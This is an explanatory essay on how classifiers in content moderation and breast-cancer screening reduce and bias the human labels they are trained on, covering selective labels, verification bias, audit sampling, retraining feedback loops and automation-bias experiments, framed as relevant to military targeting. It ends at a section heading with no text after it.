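# Automation and the shrinking supply of human labels in content moderation and medical imaging, and what it implies for military targeting

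## How a classifier trained on human decisions reduces the supply of them

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments and videos may stay on an online platform. Screening radiology means deciding which X-rays or scans of apparently healthy people show signs of disease. Both require enormous numbers of small judgements, and nearly all come out the same way. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites an estimate by the Berlin company Vara that about 97% of screening mammograms (breast X-rays) are normal. Facebook's owner, Meta, reports in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that bullying and harassment made up 0.07 to 0.08% of content views on Facebook in early 2025. The share of cases that are truly positive, meaning that they show a cancer or break a rule, is called the prevalence, which platforms usually measure as a share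 of views.

Work of that kind lends itself to automation, usually with a classifier, a program that scores how likely each case is to be positive. In both fields, classifiers learn from decisions that people have already recorded. They therefore depend on a supply of human decisions, but they are installed mainly to make most of those decisions unnecessary.

The same question arises for military targeting because armed forces use similar software to pick possible targets out of imagery and other surveillance data, and people review its selections. A mistake there can kill civilians. Researchers have published far more about moderation and mammography than about military systems, so anyone looking for evidence has to start with those two fields.

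### The loop

Suppose first that people decide every case, as they nearly do in European breast screening. MedTech Dive notes that the standard of care there is for two radiologists to interpret each mammogram. They decide whether to ask the woman back for more tests (a call-back). The assumption is only partly true of large platforms. Meta's *How technology detects violations* points out that people post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, more than any workforce could review. Meta's reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on posts that users had reported. The record of human decisions in moderation was therefore already skewed toward reported posts, and later classifiers are not the only cause of its imbalance.

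A label is the recorded answer for one case, such as whether a post violates policy or whether a scan shows cancer. Meta's reviewers also mark which policy a post broke, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) calls such labels crucial to training the models behind enforcement. Training adjusts the classifier until its scores agree with the labels, so it learns the labellers' habits along with their knowledge. *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) points out that a system trained on comments people have labelled for offensiveness is subject to the "idiosyncratic norms" of those particular people.

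Next the operator sets a threshold, or more often two. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes the general form. The classifier estimates the probability that a case is positive. Below the lower threshold the case gets an automatic no, at or above the upper threshold it gets an automatic yes, and anything in between goes to a person. The cases sent to people form the flagged queue. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a similar division, in which a model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system may then delete the post, demote it or send it to reviewers.

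A hypothetical example shows how this affects the record. Suppose a classifier scores 100,000 posts and its scores are accurate probabilities. Of these, 95,000 fall below the lower threshold with an average score of 0.002, 1,000 fall above the upper one with an average of 0.97, and the 4,000 in between average 0.3. People now label only those 4,000, or 4% of the stream. If they make no mistakes, they find 1,200 violating posts, and the classifier correctly removes another 970 along with 30 that break no rules. Precision, the share of removed posts that really violate, is nearly 99%. But the expected number of violating posts among those left up automatically is 0.002 × 95,000, or 190. Sensitivity, the share of violating posts that the system catches, is therefore 2,170 out of 2,360, or 92%. The operator can check precision by rereading the removed posts, but checking sensitivity requires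 searching for the 190 among the 95,000 posts that nobody reviews.

Muric and Minton also work out where a limited number of reviews does the most good. If the aim is overall accuracy, reviewing a case saves an expected min(*p*, 1 − *p*) errors. This is highest at *p* = 0.5, so the best policy sends people the cases nearest to even odds. That policy is sensible for today's decisions, but it leaves the operator with no human answers where the classifier is most confident. The derivation also assumes that the classifier's scores there are right and that reviewers make no mistakes.

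Engineers then train the next version on reviewers' decisions about the queued posts. Meta feeds every reviewer decision back into training. These decisions are selective labels, which exist only for cases that an earlier human or machine decision picked out. The 95,000 posts that received an automatic no add no labels to the training data, unless engineers count the classifier's own answer as a label.

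*TAR on Social Media* (2021) reduces moderation to two phases, one in which people decide with a machine's help and one in which the trained model decides alone. This is a fair simplification, but a platform cannot stay in the automatic phase for long, because its rules and its users' language keep changing and the model needs new examples. Radiology models are updated more slowly, since updating a medical model is a regulated step. In June 2026 a US Food and Drug Administration order on software that takes measurements from medical images created a device class for products with a "predetermined change control plan", a plan for later modifications that the regulator reviews in advance (FDA (2026)). A mammography classifier is thus unlikely to learn from radiologists' decisions the day after they are made, and any damage to its labels would appear from one version to the next.

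### Reordering, reducing and removing

People use the word triage for several arrangements that have quite different effects on the supply of labels.

In its mildest use, the software only changes the order in which people see cases, and a person still reads each one. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), which began with Viz.ai's product ContaCT, requires this for one class of radiology software. It specifies that the device alerts clinicians to urgent images and "does not remove cases from a reading queue". The number of labels stays the same, but their timing can change a lot. In a simulation that AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can assist in triaging abnormal chest x-rays* describes, the wait for a report on a critical X-ray fell from 11.2 days to 2.7, while the wait for a normal one rose from 7.5 days to 13.

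Meta likewise ranks posts for human review by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to violate policy. This resembles radiology only if the reviewers reach the end of the list. When more posts arrive than they can review, they never see the low-ranked ones.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to standard double reading by two radiologists or to a process in which AI sent each examination to one radiologist or two. The AI process cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*. Every examination still got a human label, but many no longer got an independent second reading, which removed the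 disagreements between readers that show which cases are hard.

Moderation has no clear counterpart, probably because posts seldom get a second review that could be dropped. *Venire* (2024), which presents a system for sending contested posts to panels of volunteer moderators, notes that real moderation logs are largely "singly labeled". Meta moved in the opposite direction in early 2025, when it began requiring several layers of review before some removals.

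Removal takes cases away from people altogether. Meta reported in the same 2025 update that it was using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to remove posts from review queues when it was highly confident that they broke no rule. In September 2026 Vara announced what Constantin describes as the world's first regulatory clearance for AI that closes a breast screening case alone. The software reports the examinations it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist looking at them, and sends every other examination to at least one radiologist. The clearance covers only organised population screening, and it permits this use without showing how many mammograms go unread by radiologists. More than half of Germany's screening programme runs on Vara's software, but MedTech Dive notes that the rollout of the autonomous mode will follow each country's guidelines and readiness.

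A single product can support these different arrangements. Grand Challenge's *Vara*, a catalogue entry based on the vendor's own information from March 2025, lists one product for reordering the worklist, for choosing between single and double reading, and for no reading. A screening programme could move from the mildest of these uses to the most drastic without buying another product.

### Where labels can still come from

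Once a classifier handles most cases, four sources of labels can remain, but content moderation and medical imaging do not have them to the same extent.

Content moderation and medical imaging both produce labels when people review the cases a classifier has flagged. These labels require little extra work, because someone had to make the decision anyway, and they are good for checking precision. *QUEST* (2021), a simulation study of moderation queues, describes a check in which a platform sends reviewers a sample of the posts its classifiers have flagged. Even a large sample of these posts contains no information about the posts that the classifiers missed or correctly left alone.

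For an audit sample, the operator draws cases at random, with a known probability, and has people label them whatever the classifier's answer was. Platforms already have such samples because they need them to estimate the prevalence of violating content. Screening programmes in which two radiologists read every mammogram have had little use for them, but a programme that stopped human reading of the mammograms an AI had cleared would have to set one up by asking radiologists to read some of those mammograms. Vara's monitoring system instead tracks signals such as each site's cancer detection rate and call-back rate, and returns the site to full human reading if they leave set limits, according to the company. These rates can reveal that something has gone wrong at a clinic, but not which of the cleared women has a tumour.

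An audit sample also differs from a gold set, a fixed collection of cases that experts have carefully labelled. A gold set is useful for testing a new reviewer or model, but it becomes outdated as the incoming cases change.

Appeals and second opinions are another source of human labels. Users can contest a platform's decision to take down their post or account. Meta is moving toward AI-first enforcement in 2026, but people still make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). Appeals correct wrongful removals but are little help with a harmful post that stayed up, since its author has no reason to complain and somebody else has to report it. In radiology, the equivalent is the second reader. The British screening programme uses two readers plus arbitration, as NICE's *Artificial intelligence in mammography* notes,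 and reducing human reading cuts this source of labels.

The last source is the outcome label, which comes from later events rather than from a reviewer. The fields differ in this respect. In medical imaging, a pathologist can check biopsy tissue for cancer, regardless of how the radiologist or the software read the mammogram. Biopsies alone would still be selective, because mostly women who are called back after screening have one. Interval cancers help to fill the gap. Gommers and colleagues define these as primary breast cancers that screening had not detected and that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last scheduled one. A woman can appear in that count whether the AI or two radiologists cleared her. The drawbacks are the wait of up to two years and considerable ambiguity, as many of these tumours were not visible on the earlier mammogram, so an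 interval cancer is not necessarily a reading error.

A moderation label records how a written policy applies to a post, so it can't be checked against physical evidence such as a tissue sample. Meta's *How review teams work* gives the example of a racial slur, which is hate speech from one person and self-empowerment from another. A reviewer gets such a case wrong if the people who wrote the policy, or more careful reviewers, would have decided otherwise. For most categories, a human label can be checked only against other human labels. Fraud is a partial exception, because a victim may report a loss.

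This makes moderation especially exposed to label drift, a change over time in how the same kind of case is labelled because the rules, training, tools or reviewers have changed. At the end of 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to new reviewer training and review workflows, which altered how people labelled the samples. Data drift is a change in the cases themselves. When a clinic replaces its mammography machine, its images will look slightly different even if nobody has changed how they identify cancer, which is why Vara's system tracks hardware changes. An outsider who sees only a prevalence figure cannot tell label drift from data drift. Having current reviewers relabel an old gold set would help, because its cases have not changed.

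### Fewer, unrepresentative, influenced

The loop can harm the supply of labels in three ways.

The most obvious effect is that humans make fewer decisions. The reduction matters most for rare kinds of violation or tumour, which had few examples to begin with. Meta maintains, however, that many decisions under its old report-driven system "weren't that useful" for improving its technology, and that a queue of harder cases improves it faster. Machine help can also increase the number of labels. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google system that shows video reviewers hints about where violations may be. In the three policy areas reported, the number of positive labels rose by about 12% within three months.

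Labels can also be unrepresentative, even when there are many of them. *Venire* notes that moderators choose which cases in the queue to decide, so a model trained on their log may perform worse than it should. A test set from the same log cannot reveal the full problem. To reveal it, moderators would have to label extra cases from outside the queue, which they do not need to do for any pending decision.

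Finally, the machine can influence the labels. In Google's system, the reviewers' corrected answers go back to train the model that produced the hints, so the model would also learn from any undue deference to them. Deodhar and colleagues saw little automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough independent checking. Reviewers accepted 35% of the hints, close to the 40% precision to which the team had tuned them, and 56% of the violating segments they submitted overlapped with no hint. These figures are somewhat reassuring, but reviewers who accepted some wrong hints and rejected as many right ones would produce the same acceptance rate. The team got better protection by testing its models on labels that people had made without machine-generated segments. Even that would not detect deskilling, the loss of a person's unaided ability after working with automation,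 because a deskilled reviewer also labels worse with the hints switched off.

Hiring more reviewers for the flagged queue produces more labels with the same skew. A random audit sample corrects the skew, but the classifier still influences the labels if auditors can see its score while they work.

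## What statistical theory and simulations predict

By the early 1980s, medical statisticians were studying what an analyst can learn from records in which an earlier decision determined who got an answer. They faced this problem because doctors rarely order a definitive test for a patient whose first test was negative. Computer scientists returned to it in the 2010s, when they tried to compare algorithms with judges. More recent simulations, mostly of hospitals, examine what happens when engineers retrain a model on data that the model has affected.

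### Selective labels and positivity

A court learns whether a defendant would come back only if the judge releases them on bail. Released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants, so a model that predicts well for them may predict badly for those who were detained. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this difficulty its name.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, express the selective labels problem in symbols. *X* is the recorded features of a case, *Y* is the true answer, and *D* = 1 means a decision that leads to a label. The engineer wants P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the probability of a positive given the features, but training on labelled cases estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the probability among cases that somebody has already selected. The two are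 equal if selection is independent of the true answer among cases with the same recorded features. That is doubtful for bail, since a judge may notice things in the courtroom that aren't recorded in the file.

A separate condition, positivity, requires every type of case to have some chance of a label: P(*D* = 1 | *X* = *x*) > 0 for every *x* that occurs. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where a person arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A model trained only on released defendants will still produce a score for a murder defendant, but only by extrapolating from people accused of other crimes. More data on released defendants would not help, so the analyst has to add an assumption or find a way to label some of the missing cases.

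Unlike a judge, an automated queue that selects posts by a threshold on a classifier's score uses only inputs that the platform has stored, so hidden reasons for selection largely disappear (they come back if user reports also feed the queue). But positivity fails completely, because posts below the threshold have no chance of being labeled. A fixed threshold also lacks the disagreement among judges that Lakkaraju and colleagues used to evaluate algorithms, in which a lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict one would detain.

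De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed filling the gap by assuming that where experts almost always decide the same way, their decision can serve as the label. They tested this on the first referral for each of 47,305 children reported to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County. Call workers there choose which reports to investigate, and the county has data on what happened to the child only if they do. Adding the assumed labels made no difference to overall accuracy on the real data, probably because the workers dismissed few calls predictably enough for the assumption to apply. In a partly artificial version of the data, with a large group of calls that workers always dismissed, the model trained only on observed outcomes did badly, but this was visible only when the test set included the dismissed calls.

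The hotline result is a reason not to assume that selective labels always do damage. But the remedy does not work when a classifier fills the queue. The consistent decision-maker is then the classifier, and accepting its confident "no" as a label assumes that the classifier is right, which is what needs checking.

### Verification bias in medical tests

Medical researchers call the same problem verification bias. Patients with a positive scan get a biopsy and most patients with a negative scan do not, so a study that counts only biopsied patients overstates the scan's sensitivity and understates its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

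Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 hypothetical patients. The scan is abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of those have a biopsy, and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy anyway and 5 have cancer. Counting biopsied patients only, sensitivity is 50 out of 55, or 91%. The correction assumes that the biopsied patients in each group are typical of that group, and scales them up:

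sensitivity = (100 × 50/75) ÷ (100 × 50/75 + 400 × 5/40) = 66.7 ÷ 116.7 = 57%

Specificity rises from 58% to 91%. The naive analysis would have made the scan look sensitive but prone to false alarms, when it actually misses over two-fifths of cancers and raises few false alarms.

According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the predictive values of a test stay unbiased without correction if the test result alone decides who gets verified. Precision is a predictive value, so labels from the flagged queue measure it well.

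Another complication in breast screening is that women who are called back are checked by biopsy, while the others are mostly checked by waiting for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positives than for negatives inflates both sensitivity and specificity. A slow-growing tumour that a reader missed may not surface before the next screening round, and until then the woman is recorded as correctly cleared.

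### A million posts

Moderation fits the same scheme, with human review in place of the biopsy. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts in a month and 10,000 break a rule. Most of the 10,000 are of a kind the classifier detects well, but 1,500 are of a new kind, perhaps using a new slang term. The classifier flags 20,000 posts, and reviewers label all of them correctly.

| | Known type | New type | All violations |
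|---|---|---|---|
| In the stream | 8,500 | 1,500 | 10,000 |
| Flagged and labelled | 7,925 | 75 | 8,000 |
| Missed | 575 | 1,425 | 2,000 |
| Sensitivity | 93% | 5% | 80% |

The platform can see only the middle row of counts. It can calculate from that row that precision is 40%, since 8,000 of the 20,000 flagged posts are real violations, but it cannot calculate the 80%. The new type makes up 15% of real violations but only 0.9% of labelled ones, so an engineer who retrains on the queue gives the next classifier few examples of it to learn from.

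The queue also gives little warning when the classifier misses more violations. If the new type doubles to 3,000 posts the next month and nothing else changes, the classifier catches 150 of them instead of 75. Reviewers then confirm 8,075 violations, an increase of less than 1%, while true sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%.

Without further assumptions, the labelled data show only that sensitivity lies between 0.8%, if all 980,000 unflagged posts are violations, and 100%, if none are. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, uses work by Ben-Michael and colleagues from the same year to explain how far statisticians can narrow such ranges. If a court or lender randomly assigns AI advice to some human decisions and not to others, an analyst can calculate exactly how much the advice changed the quality of the decisions. For an AI system that would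 decide alone, the analyst can calculate only a range, whose width depends on how often the AI would approve cases that the humans refused. D'Amour had met this problem as a student while consulting for a small-loans company. He could check the applicants whom the AI would have turned down, but those whom only the AI would have accepted had received no loan and so had no repayment record.

Moderators can obtain missing labels more easily than lenders or judges can, because an unflagged post usually still exists and somebody can read it. When a lender refuses an applicant, there is no repayment record to check.

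Suppose the platform draws 10,000 of the 980,000 unflagged posts at random and has people label them. They should find about 20 violations. Each sampled post stands for 98, so the estimate is about 2,000 missed violations. With so few violations found, the estimate depends a good deal on chance. In 95% of such samples, it would fall between roughly 1,100 and 2,900, which puts sensitivity between 73% and 88%. That range is wide, but the sample needs half as many labels as the queue did.

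### Repairing the training set

The audit sample can also be used to correct the next classifier's training data through inverse-probability weighting. Each labelled post gets a weight of 1 divided by its probability of being labelled. Flagged posts were certain to be labelled, so each has a weight of 1. An unflagged post had a 10,000 in 980,000 chance, so its weight is 98.

If 14 of the 20 violations in the sample are of the new type and 6 are of the known type, roughly as the table implies, the weighted totals are 75 + 14 × 98 = 1,447 for the new type and 7,925 + 6 × 98 = 8,513 for the known type. The new type then accounts for 14.5% of violations, close to the true 15%. The weights matter more than the extra posts. If the engineer added the sample to the queue and counted every post once, the new type's share would rise only from 0.9% to 1.1%.

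Weighting restores the proportions but does not make the examples more varied. The classifier still has only 89 examples of the new type to learn from, and 14 of them carry nearly all the weight. An engineer would probably use them to search for similar posts. An operator can also sample suspicious posts at a higher rate, as Pinterest does, provided that it records each post's probability of selection and none is zero.

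The correction becomes unreliable when the sample contains very few misses. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%. They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the disease and 10% of all participants had the definitive test. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The true AUC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. A study of 100 people who all had the definitive test would have been about as precise.

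The same fragility appears in published work. A study of a test for human papillomavirus reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no false negatives, and a single one would have reduced the figure to 70%. A heart-scan study with 32 false negatives had a much more stable estimate of 65%, which would have changed by only three points if it had found 25 or 40 instead.

The reliability of a sensitivity estimate therefore depends on the number of misses that the auditors find. Had the platform sampled 1,000 unflagged posts instead of 10,000, it would have expected to find two violations, and about one such sample in eight would have contained none. A platform that took a sample with no violations as proof of perfect sensitivity would be badly wrong.

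### Retraining on data that a model has shaped

The calculations so far cover a single round. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated many rounds, using records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays in which roughly 10% of patients died. When their model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the simulated doctor believes it with a fixed probability. If the doctor believes it, the patient gets palliative care instead of treatment and dies, and the recorded death makes the wrong prediction look correct. The researchers then retrain the model on the altered records, reset its threshold, and test it on patients whose records they did not alter.

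The simulation started with a false positive rate, the share of survivors whom the model wrongly predicts will die, of 20%. When doctors always believed the model, the rate kept rising as the model was updated. The AUC of a simple statistical model barely changed, because retraining raised everyone's scores without much changing their order. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would not have noticed the rise in false positives.

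How the researchers updated the model made a large difference. With clean labels, a model refitted every year did better than one trained on data up to 1997 and never updated, but the feedback loop reversed that result. Refitting on the past year alone, which earlier research had recommended for keeping up with changes in hospital records, was among the worst choices. Keeping all the original training data slowed the damage, as did having more sceptical doctors. Adam and colleagues describe their study as "a worst-case analysis", and its assumption that every wrongly abandoned patient dies is extreme.

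The same algorithm is more plausible as a model of human review. In each round, the simulation turns a fixed share of the model's false positives into positive labels. Moderators do the same when automation bias leads them to accept some wrong flags, and this can happen without anyone being killed. In the million-post example, 12,000 flagged posts break no rule. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 10% of those, 1,200 false violations would join the 8,000 real ones, and 13% of the positive labels would be wrong.

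Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used the records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems to study what happens when a model is right and doctors make good use of it. When a model correctly warns that a patient is likely to die, doctors intervene and the patient lives, the record pairs a dangerous set of symptoms with survival, which the researchers call a label inversion. They divided the data into ten periods, let the model influence each period after the first, and retrained it after every period with a threshold that would catch 90% of deaths.

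Even when only 5% of correct warnings saved a life, one round of retraining reduced specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 and the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance stabilized after two or three rounds. Specificity varied widely between periods even without feedback, so the average over all rounds is a better guide than the first drop. That average fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when 5% of correct warnings saved a life, and to 0.41 when half did. Excluding the patients whose treatment the model had changed did not fully restore specificity.

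The figures for the 5% case also include the effect of neglect, which the simulation represented by turning 1% of the model's correct all-clears into deaths. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die, and the model has the sensitivity and specificity above. It correctly flags 90 of those 100, and the 5% case inverts four or five of their labels. It also correctly clears about 400 survivors, and neglect inverts another four labels. Neglect may therefore account for much of the decline at the low end, since a model that must catch 90% of recorded deaths has to lower its threshold a long way to include patients who looked healthy. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining does harm even without neglect, but the 0.27 should not be attributed solely to saving one patient in twenty.

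The damage can also spread to other models. When using a model to predict kidney injury prevented some of the resulting deaths, a new model trained on the same hospital's records to predict death started with a specificity of 0.58 instead of 0.63.

Both simulations test what happens when labels become wrong or misleading. Because every patient keeps a label, the simulations provide no evidence about what happens when labels become scarce.

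### Changed outcomes and missing labels

Two papers from 2025 examine how a prediction can alter what it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients and still look accurate afterwards. Its main example is a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and reserves treatment for patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it.

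An invented example shows why the usual check fails. Suppose there are 100 patients in each group. When all of them received radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group were alive after six months. Under the new policy, only 25 of the fast group live that long. Fifteen more people have died, but the model's AUC has risen from 0.60 to 0.68 because the survival gap it predicted between the groups has widened.

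The paper also proves that if a model's predicted risks match the observed ones both before and after doctors start using it, the model has had no effect on outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only where treatment made no difference. The proofs cover a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In the paper's numerical experiments, some models were harmful under ordinary treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

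*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses hypothetical patients to show how a prediction can help cause the outcome it predicts or lead doctors to prevent it. In one case, a hospital denies a scarce life-support treatment, which oxygenates the blood outside the body, to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for certain transplant patients, so the hospital refuses them the treatment and they die. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance for such patients. In another case, the model predicts dangerously low blood pressure, doctors prevent it, and the model appears to have exaggerated the risk.

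In the transplant example, the refusals led to worse outcomes in the new records. The refusals also made it impossible to learn how such patients fare with the treatment, which is a failure of positivity.

Missing labels and changed outcomes need different remedies. Random sampling recovers missing labels, but if a model has changed the outcomes, a random sample of patients contains the changed outcomes in their usual proportion. An analyst then needs to know which predictions doctors acted on, or to have a comparison group whose doctors did not have the model. Balcarcel et al. and van Amsterdam et al. both recommend trials that give the model to randomly chosen hospitals or teams and withhold it from others.

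Mammogram reading and content moderation are mostly cases of missing labels. Vaid and colleagues point out that diagnostic models, which identify what is already the case, are immune to label inversions. The software's output doesn't change whether a tumour was present on the day of the scan, and deleting a post doesn't change whether it contained a slur. Enforcement may change what people post later, but that is data drift. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid says that the findings are "equally applicable outside of health care settings". That is plausible for forecasting models but goes too far for moderation, and the 0.44 and 0.27 don't measure how quickly a content classifier would deteriorate.

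### When fewer labels need do no harm

Under this theory, a shrinking number of labels is not harmful in itself. An audit's precision depends on how many misses it finds and hardly at all on the size of the stream. If the platform grew to ten million posts with the same mix, 10,000 random labels would estimate sensitivity as well as before, although they would cover only a tenth of the previous share of cleared posts. An operator with a good classifier, a stable stream and a modest random sample could stop labelling most cases and lose very little.

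Muric and Minton simulated their two-threshold system with several distributions of scores, and in each of them further review added little once people had seen the doubtful cases. They also applied the method to their company's software for matching records that refer to the same person or thing. With fewer than 3% of pairs sent to people, the expected F1, a score that combines precision and sensitivity, was above 0.985. But they had no true answers for those pairs and calculated the score from the classifier's own probabilities. If the classifier assigned high probabilities to wrong answers for a whole type of case, as it does for the new posts in the example, the calculation would not reveal the errors.

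Better evidence for the optimistic view comes from two models in daily use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) describe in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*. The first predicts readmission to hospital, and its performance largely held for just over four years. The second predicts suicidal behaviour. In its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. That number rose to 136 in February 2021, when the hospital began applying the model to a much broader group of patients, but it was still only 22 among the original patients. The rise therefore came mostly from the change in patients rather than a decline in the model's performance. The hospital could distinguish these causes because it had records of what happened to patients regardless of the model's predictions. A moderation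 platform has no such record unless it pays for an audit sample.

The argument's assumption of stability is weakest in moderation, because people who want to evade a rule have a reason to change what they post. Small changes are also hard to catch. If the new type in the example numbered 150 posts instead of 1,500, nearly a quarter of audit samples would contain none of the new posts that the classifier missed.

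Models of review workflows also tend to leave out reviewers' mistakes, as Muric and Minton deliberately do. The million-post example left them out too, which distorts the audit much more than the flagged queue. Suppose that reviewers wrongly mark 0.2% of innocent posts as violations. In the queue, that adds 24 false violations to 8,000 real ones. In the audit sample, it adds 20 false violations to 20 real ones, which doubles the estimate of missed violations from 2,000 to about 4,000. A platform that has measured its reviewers' error rates can correct for this, but those rates may change once reviewers see a classifier's answer as they work.

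## Laboratory experiments on people who review after a machine

A classifier can change how people review by showing them its answer while they decide and by altering the mix of cases they see. Experimenters can study both effects because they choose cases whose answers they already know. They can also plant errors in the machine's answers, which nobody would do with real patients.

### Wrong answers on the screen

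In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each came with a suggested category from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Accuracy depended heavily on whether the suggestion was right:

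| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that these figures don't apply directly to clinics, since the system was simulated. The radiologists also always saw a suggestion, so the gaps in the table combine the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice.

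In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues measured the harm separately. Ten readers from the British screening programme read the same 60 cases twice, first alone and then, six weeks later, with commercial software. On 14 cancers that the software failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% when they read alone to 39% when they used the software. Eye-tracking cameras showed that their gaze also settled on points in these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

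The software had also marked suspicious areas on 14 healthy women's mammograms. Specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the software, although simply following its marks should have led readers to call more of these women back. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, in which the software put three marks on a normal mammogram and scored them between 10 and 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when working alone, but only two did with the software. The low scores may have reassured readers. The round with AI always came second, and readers may also have been more reluctant to call anyone back in that round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity regardless of what the software had marked. Automation bias may therefore not account for the whole 32-point fall.

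In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine people read 20 brain scans, and the AI's false alarms did not sway the most experienced readers. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of ratings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among the most experienced, it stayed at 63%. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings.

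### Why accurate advice may not help

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them. When they saw its predictions, the probabilities they gave moved toward those predictions, but their diagnoses did not improve on average. Their diagnoses improved when the AI's predictions were very confident and worsened when they were uncertain.

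Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own impression, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose, for example, that a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia before the X-ray is read. A radiologist notices a shadow and raises the probability to 50%. The AI, reacting to the same shadow, also gives 50%. Its prediction adds no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 50%, but one who treated it as independent evidence would go up to 90%.

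The radiologists could underuse the AI's many good predictions and still be misled by a few very bad ones, so the finding that they gave its answers too little weight does not necessarily contradict the mammography experiments. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the truth, seeing it reduced the radiologists' average error by 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, seeing it increased their error by about 17 points. Only 371 assessments were in that group, compared with 176,130 in the most accurate one. The two papers share several authors and an experimental design, so they do not independently confirm each other.

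Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, a specialism in chest imaging, familiarity with AI tools and unaided accuracy all failed to predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. They also found a statistical problem that may have misled earlier researchers. A radiologist who does badly on some cases by chance will probably do better on a second reading, with or without AI. If researchers use the same cases to measure unaided skill and the benefit of AI, weaker radiologists will seem to gain more. This difference disappeared when Yu and colleagues used separate cases for the two measurements.

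This is a reason to be cautious about the protection that seniority seemed to give in the two smaller studies. An operator who assigns senior staff to check the AI can't assume that they will resist its mistakes. The effect isn't always harmful, however. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* cites a study, published a week after the British eye-tracking experiment, in which AI help raised general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists.

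### Moderators with hints and verdicts

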